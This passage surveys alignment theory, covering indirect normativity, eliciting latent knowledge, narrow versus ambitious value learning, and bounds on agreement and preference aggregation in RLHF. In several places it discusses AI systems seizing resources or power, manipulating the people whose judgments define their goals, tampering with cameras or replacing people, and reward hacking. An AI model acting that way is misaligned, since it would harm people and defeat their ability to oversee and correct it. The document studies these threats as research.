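For example, a system might have to estimate whether a particular number close to a million is prime when it has time for only a few checks.

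| What the system has worked out | Reasonable probability that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% |
| It isn't divisible by 2 | 14% |
| It isn't divisible by 2 or 3 | 22% |
| It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 27% |

The number either is or isn't prime, but 27% is a good estimate because about 27% of the numbers near a million that pass all three checks are prime.

An estimate can also be good enough to act on long before it is certain. Suppose a system deciding what to do with a valley thinks there is a 60% chance that the simulated people would want farms there and a 40% chance that they would want wilderness. Building farms now is worth 1 if they want farms and 0 if they don't, for an average of 0.6. Leaving the valley alone until the answer is clearer is worth 0.9 either way, slightly less than 1 because of the delay, so the system should wait. Christiano makes a related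 argument that a system able to follow any reasoning that people can will avoid whatever people suspect U would count as bad, such as torture.

The comparison with primes overstates how well developers could test a system's predictions about human reflection. Anyone can test a method of estimating primes on numbers small enough to check. Developers could test predictions of what a reviewer concludes after two hours of reflection, or perhaps after a month, but they have no completed thousand-year deliberations to compare with the system's estimates.

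### Could a real system reason about it?

One contributor to *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* doubts that the system could follow the reasoning about torture. Suppose developers replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. A search with unlimited computation could still recover the data, so U would be just as precise. People who know where the code came from could still infer that U probably counts torture as bad, but a system with only the formal definition couldn't, because the code would look like random digits to it.

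The usual reply is that the system can also observe the world. If it notices that people are good at predicting other people, it can borrow their methods or ask them. The contributor answers that the system would first need a usable model of a human, and that it's unclear what it could ask when nobody can formally define "torture". The objection seems less serious for systems that have learned from vast amounts of human writing, which start with a lot of information about what people think of torture. They would still have to connect that information to the abstract definition of U.

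The system could also be dangerous if it is slow to form a good estimate of U. Until it has one, nothing else in its goal gives it a reason to treat people well, and it might take over resources to improve the estimate. A defender of the proposal argues that a system clever enough to see that taking over the world would help should also see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. That is plausible if the system learns about people before it becomes powerful, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

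### Could the system influence the answer?

The simulated people may study the AI system before choosing a number, which could let the system influence them. It can't send them a message, but if they predict its behavior, it can behave in whatever way makes them more likely to choose a high number, much as a negotiator might build a reputation for never backing down. Another contributor to the discussion considered this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

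The simulated people could protect themselves by working in isolation and not running the AI system, or any other dangerous program, until they know how to do it safely. But they can't ignore the system forever, because a number that didn't depend on its behaviour would give it no guidance. The defence therefore relies on them becoming wiser than the system before they examine it. Unlimited computation makes this more likely, though one person working alone has to avoid serious mistakes early on.

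A system that learns its goals from real people can interfere more directly. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when such agents have a reason to manipulate what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if people decide they want roads and 4 if they decide they want parks, so it has a reason to talk them into roads. Giving it 6 extra points whenever they choose parks would remove that reason, but the agent would also have no reason to stop somebody else from manipulating them.

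### Where the reflection might end

Even a perfectly isolated deliberation may not have a single natural conclusion. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that every decision about the simulation could affect the result. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but being able to go hungry is also partly why people sympathise with others. The developers would have to decide whether to include hunger and how long to run the simulation, and these seemingly technical decisions would be ethical ones.

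Christiano proposes letting the reflection continue until it has probably converged. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also allows that the best values might attract nearly everyone who thinks for long enough. But the same person might settle on different views depending on which books and colleagues they started with. The definition would then depend on an arbitrary choice of starting point, even though each deliberation had converged. A powerful system that optimises a slightly wrong conclusion could also magnify the error, as happens with reward models.

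The setting could also change people's values. Christiano notes that someone with an apparently infinite computer would soon realise that their situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people. If their values are partly selfish, they might direct the AI system to benefit their simulated self instead of the living person they were modelled on.

The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem for full-information accounts in 1994, arguing that a single informed self may be unable to compare all the lives a person could lead. If the person lived through each life in turn, the earlier ones would affect how the person experienced the later ones. For example, someone who has already experienced other ways of life can't learn what it is like to live in a closed religious community without ever having known an alternative. Forgetting each life before starting the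 next would avoid this, but the person would then have to recover all those memories at the end and somehow weigh them from one point of view.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information could change someone so much that their actual self would have no reason to defer to the informed one. A reviewer who learns about the fault in patch A will probably accept the verdict they would have reached after tracing the code for two hours. But they might reasonably reject the verdict of a version of themselves who remembers a thousand lives and no longer cares about software, friends or food.

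If the actual person chose the conditions of reflection, they would have more reason to accept the result, but they would be choosing with their present misconceptions. Letting the idealised person choose would be circular, because the conditions determine who that person is. These objections matter most for questions on which reasonable deliberations would reach different conclusions, and they give little reason to doubt that patch A is faulty.

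### Relying on people who could actually exist

By 2021, Christiano had moved away from the idea of a single person deliberating with an infinite computer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, is mainly about getting AI systems to report what they know. A system might predict that a camera will show happy people and also know that someone will have tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train the system to reveal the tampering.

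The report's section on indirect normativity, quoted in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, assumes that researchers have solved the reporting problem, so that AI systems truthfully answer clear questions about consequences that people can understand. "How good are the consequences of this action?" isn't such a question, especially for the distant future, so the proposal uses a chain of delegation. A person today picks a possible future person whose judgment they would trust more, such as themselves after more time to think in safety. That person picks another, and so on, until someone is wise enough to evaluate what the AI system did.

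Christiano later gave two reasons for the change. The main one was doubt about whether an AI system capable of gaining power could reason about the abstract 2012 definition. The new definition relies on fairly easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any system seeking power should be able to make. The lesser reason was that hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, he wants the people in the chain to be indistinguishable from real people whom the AI system is protecting.

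The price is that the system is no longer isolated from the people whose conclusions define its goal. In a related sketch, Christiano discourages tampering by asking people at short intervals how much of what they value was lost when they became who they are now:

utility = final score × (1 − first loss) × (1 − second loss) × … × (1 − last loss)

If the system replaces someone with a robot accomplice, the loss for that hour is 100% and the utility is zero, however well everything else goes. The hourly scores are multiplied because, if they were added, many good hours could make up for the replacement. But multiplication also makes small losses accumulate, so a loss of 0.001% an hour would leave 42% of the value after ten years. Christiano expects many problems with this way of combining the scores.

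The people answering must also be able to detect tampering that the AI system understands, which brings back the reporting problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) gives an impossibility result for this problem, which holds even when feedback during training is perfect.

Other difficulties come from using realistic people. A chain of delegation may lead to unlikely futures, which an AI system has no practical need to predict well. People at the end of the chain may also refuse to report that something went wrong earlier, since the system would then choose a different future and they would never exist. Christiano concedes that it's unclear how to handle this.

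### Learning only what the task requires

All these definitions belong to *ambitious value learning*, which aims to learn a goal that a powerful system could safely pursue on its own into the distant future. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn only what a person wants in the task at hand. For instance, a coding assistant could learn that the reviewer wants a patch without serious faults, to hear about any doubts, and to be able to undo the change, without having to learn what the reviewer would value after a thousand years.

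*What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that success should not require values that are safe to optimise arbitrarily hard. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes a similarly modest aim, which is for AI to give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and to keep their options open. People would still deliberate themselves, and would decide when and how AI takes part. Methods such as amplification could help them by approximating longer reflection.

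The narrow approach offers no guarantee about where a long series of well-done tasks will lead. It also has to keep asking people for judgments, which are costly and sometimes wrong, and it may carry out a bad decision that someone made in haste. The ambitious approach could in principle overrule that decision, but it removes most chances to check whether the system has understood the person correctly. Christiano expects that a system effectively pursuing someone's long-term values would probably take power away from them in the short term, to expand faster and keep them safe. If its estimate of those values were wrong, the person might no longer be able to correct it.

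## Which limits hold whatever the method?

People have to convey what they want through messages, comparisons or other choices, whether an AI system is learning a single task or a person's long-term values. The theorem about planners and rewards applies even to a learner that has observed everything a person would do. Other theorems concern limits on how much people can communicate, how many questions each person answers, and how much computation anyone can do before choosing.

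### Talking until the estimates match

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of a task's D possible states. For a code patch, the objective might be how well the patch works, and a state would specify the inputs, the library versions and everything else that matters.

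Each agent starts with a *prior*, meaning a probability for each state, and some private information that rules states out. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates of the score. Each announcement lets the others rule out states in which the speaker would have announced something else. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents,

P(the two estimates differ by at most ε) > 1 − δ

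Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can succeed within a number of messages on the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

For two agents and one objective, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²), leaving out constants. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D can be far larger. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patch and its surroundings give 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Sending that many messages at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

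D appears in the bound because the agents may start with different priors. While they disagree, each round of messages surprises at least one agent, who can then distinguish states that previously looked the same. An agent can make at most D − 1 such distinctions, so the surprises must end, and Nayebi shows that the agents can find a common prior by then. After that, their estimates move like random walks with steps of about ε, which take about 1/ε² steps to cross the range from 0 to 1. Agents who share a prior from the start can skip the first stage, so the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2005 bound for such agents doesn't depend on D.

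The formula gives a number of messages that is enough, and a better method might need far fewer. Nayebi's lower bound for every possible method is much smaller. For some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits

With two agents, one objective and ε = 0.01, this expression comes to about 27 bits. It becomes prohibitively large only with a huge number of objectives or agents, such as a separate objective for every state. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a short list. But the theorem doesn't determine how many separate objectives human values amount to.

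D does appear in a lower bound for a narrower class of methods. In these, the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way, and each message bit can shift the odds between two states only by a limited factor. In the worst case, these methods need at least on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are.

### What limited computation adds

Real people and AI systems can't calculate these estimates exactly, so Nayebi's bounded agents use sampling. To interpret a message, an agent simulates what the speaker would have said in other states, which requires simulating how the speaker interpreted earlier messages. If every level takes B samples, the total grows roughly as B to the power of the number of messages, so ten messages with B = 100 take about 10²⁰ samples.

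The resulting time bound is exponential in D. A common prior removes that term but leaves one that is exponential in 1/(ε²δ²). Nayebi calculates that even two agents with a common prior and very loose standards, ε = δ = ½, could need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Like the trillion messages, this figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long.

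Rounding messages to "high", "medium" or "low" does not change the order of the message bound. Random noise is harder to handle. The proof for bounded agents allows a small amount of noise with a triangular distribution, but it would fail with uniform noise.

Nayebi also proves that sampling can be very slow when priors differ over a rare state. If the difference is one in a billion, agents using this procedure may need about a billion samples before they send their first message. The theorem supports the conclusion that uniform sampling will miss some rare states. Nayebi goes further and infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. But a state that rare hardly affects an average score between 0 and 1, so missing it matters mainly if it is catastrophic or if training makes it common.

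Structure in the task can make all these numbers much smaller. If only ten of the 40 facts affect whether the patch works, the agents can group together states that share those ten facts, which leaves 1,024 states. But they have to know which ten facts matter, and the fault in patch A may depend on a fact that nobody listed. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, since a hurried reviewer and an AI system may agree immediately that patch A is sound despite its fault.

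### One answer from each of many people

Reward models usually combine answers from many people as if one person had given them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this can lose. They assume that each person assigns every output a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula with rationality parameter β. For a given population,

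distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

A method's overall distortion is the highest distortion it has for any population, with an unlimited number of people answering. A distortion of 2 means people could have been twice as well off on average.

Suppose an assistant can lay out an answer in 100 ways, only one of which works with screen readers. For 20% of users, that layout is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For everyone else, it is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. With β = 5, the screen-reader layout wins this share of its comparisons:

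0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50.1%

A slightly smaller minority would make it exactly 50%. Comparisons between the other layouts are also ties, so no method could find the screen-reader layout from one answer per person, however many people answered. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other. The logistic curve flattens for large differences, so a vote from someone who needs the layout counts for little more than one from someone with a firm but minor preference.

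By making the majority's preference weaker and adding more options, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one answer per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves exactly this. It looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. The proof uses an upper bound on the chance that one output beats another:

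P(A beats B) − ½ ≤ β × (u(A)/4 − k × u(B)), where k = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the right-hand side, averaged over people and outputs, can't be negative. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4k) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4k) equals the formula above.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that formula.

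| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable judges make the worst case worse because their answers reveal less about how strongly they feel, as with the judges in the restaurant recommender. For large β, the distortion of RLHF without a penalty is at least about β.

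### When the penalty makes things worse

With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. In an invented example with β = 5, a model can write reports, summaries or jokes, but its starting version almost never writes reports, and the penalty keeps reports rare. For 97% of users, a report is worth 1, a summary 0.2 and a joke 0. For the other 3%, a joke is worth 1 and the others 0.

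Summaries beat reports 3.2% of the time, and jokes beat reports 3.6% because of the enthusiastic minority. If nearly all the comparisons include a report, the reward model will score jokes above summaries. Training then produces jokes, which have an average utility of 0.03, instead of summaries, which have 0.19. In direct comparisons, people prefer summaries to jokes 71% of the time. Nash learning uses that result and so produces summaries.

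The example depends on judges comparing outputs that the starting model rarely writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared outputs are typical of the starting model. They also consider one prompt at a time, which leaves out any errors a reward model makes when generalising to new prompts.

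Asking each person two questions can reveal more than asking one. If each person's answers are independent given their utilities, 31% of people in the layout example would choose the screen-reader layout over two different alternatives, compared with 25% for any other layout. But RLHF and Nash learning don't use this pattern, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound still applies to both. Extra questions help with this problem only if the training method tracks which answers came from the same person.

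### Different answers for different groups

Developers can also give different users different policies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the system can recognise, for example from account settings. Groups may overlap, so training a policy for every combination could require about a million policies for 20 groups. Their method instead keeps one set of output probabilities per group and mixes the sets for all the groups a user belongs to.

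With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. Each person still answers only one question. The number of people needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite output that the penalty permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. An assistant that knew who used a screen reader could therefore serve those users well. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the old lower bound still applies.

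Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when a coffee was picked at random. Ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody, therefore left the worst-served group worse off than not learning at all. The test was small, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at a sample of the ratings.

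### Choices a computer could make in time

The distortion results assume that every person has a utility function and chooses by it, with some noise. When a decision has many parts, following a utility function exactly may take too much computation. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) considers people who choose among uncertain outcomes with many components, such as income from dozens of assets. Choices are *rational* in this paper if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. They are *tractable* if an algorithm could make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the options' description.

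Camara first considers cases where the components are interchangeable, as income from different assets is. If P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that certain important problems have no efficient solution, choices can be both rational and tractable only if the utility function has the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Someone with this utility function can make each decision separately, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. The restriction is severe, because an investor who cares only about total income would have to be indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. If the investor also cares about the risk to the total, the assets interact, and maximising expected utility exactly is intractable in general.

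When components aren't interchangeable, Camara allows limited interaction between them, under a stronger conjecture about computation. A person choosing where to live, which sunscreen to buy and which coat to buy can plan the purchases for each place, then choose the place. With ten places, 20 sunscreens and 20 coats, that means considering 10 × (20 + 20) = 400 options instead of 4,000 combinations. The method fails if too many decisions affect each other.

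For many objectives with more interaction than this, Camara proves that no tractable way of choosing can both satisfy the axioms of expected utility and guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff. Tractable methods that violate the axioms can guarantee a reasonable share, such as half. Some choose at random, and others build up a choice one piece at a time.

This makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. A person who uses one of these good methods will look inconsistent, and a learner that models choices as a utility function plus noise will treat part of a sensible procedure as error. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could remove some of the people who choose best. A perfectly consistent person may also be deciding each part separately and ignoring interactions they care about, in which case the utility function that fits their choices isn't the one they would endorse.

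Camara's theorems are about procedures that must work on every menu in a large class. They don't show that comparing two short answers is intractable, or how inconsistent a good procedure would look on the choices people usually face.

### Ordinary tasks and worst cases

Most tasks and populations are probably much easier than the ones in these proofs. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated coffee comparisons with β = 4, their method had a worst-group distortion of 1.09, although the theory guarantees only that it won't exceed 2.07. People's tastes in coffee don't happen to follow a pattern that makes the best option hard to identify from their votes.

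Language models also start with a lot of information about people. An earlier version of Nayebi's paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), suggests that training on human data may bring an AI system's prior close to people's. With a trillion states and a prior distance of ν = 0.001, the term Dν is about a billion bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so collecting that much information through comparisons would take at least a billion judgments. As text, it is about 125 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a large language model's training data. The information is still needed, but it is much easier to get from text than from judgments. General text can convey what programmers usually want from a patch, though probably not how one reviewer would trade speed against ease of maintenance.

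Typical cases are less reassuring after optimisation, because optimisation can make rare cases common, as it did with the outputs that contained a convincing false citation. Nayebi recommends searching for failures in the situations where safety matters most. That search has to include the outputs the trained system tends to produce.
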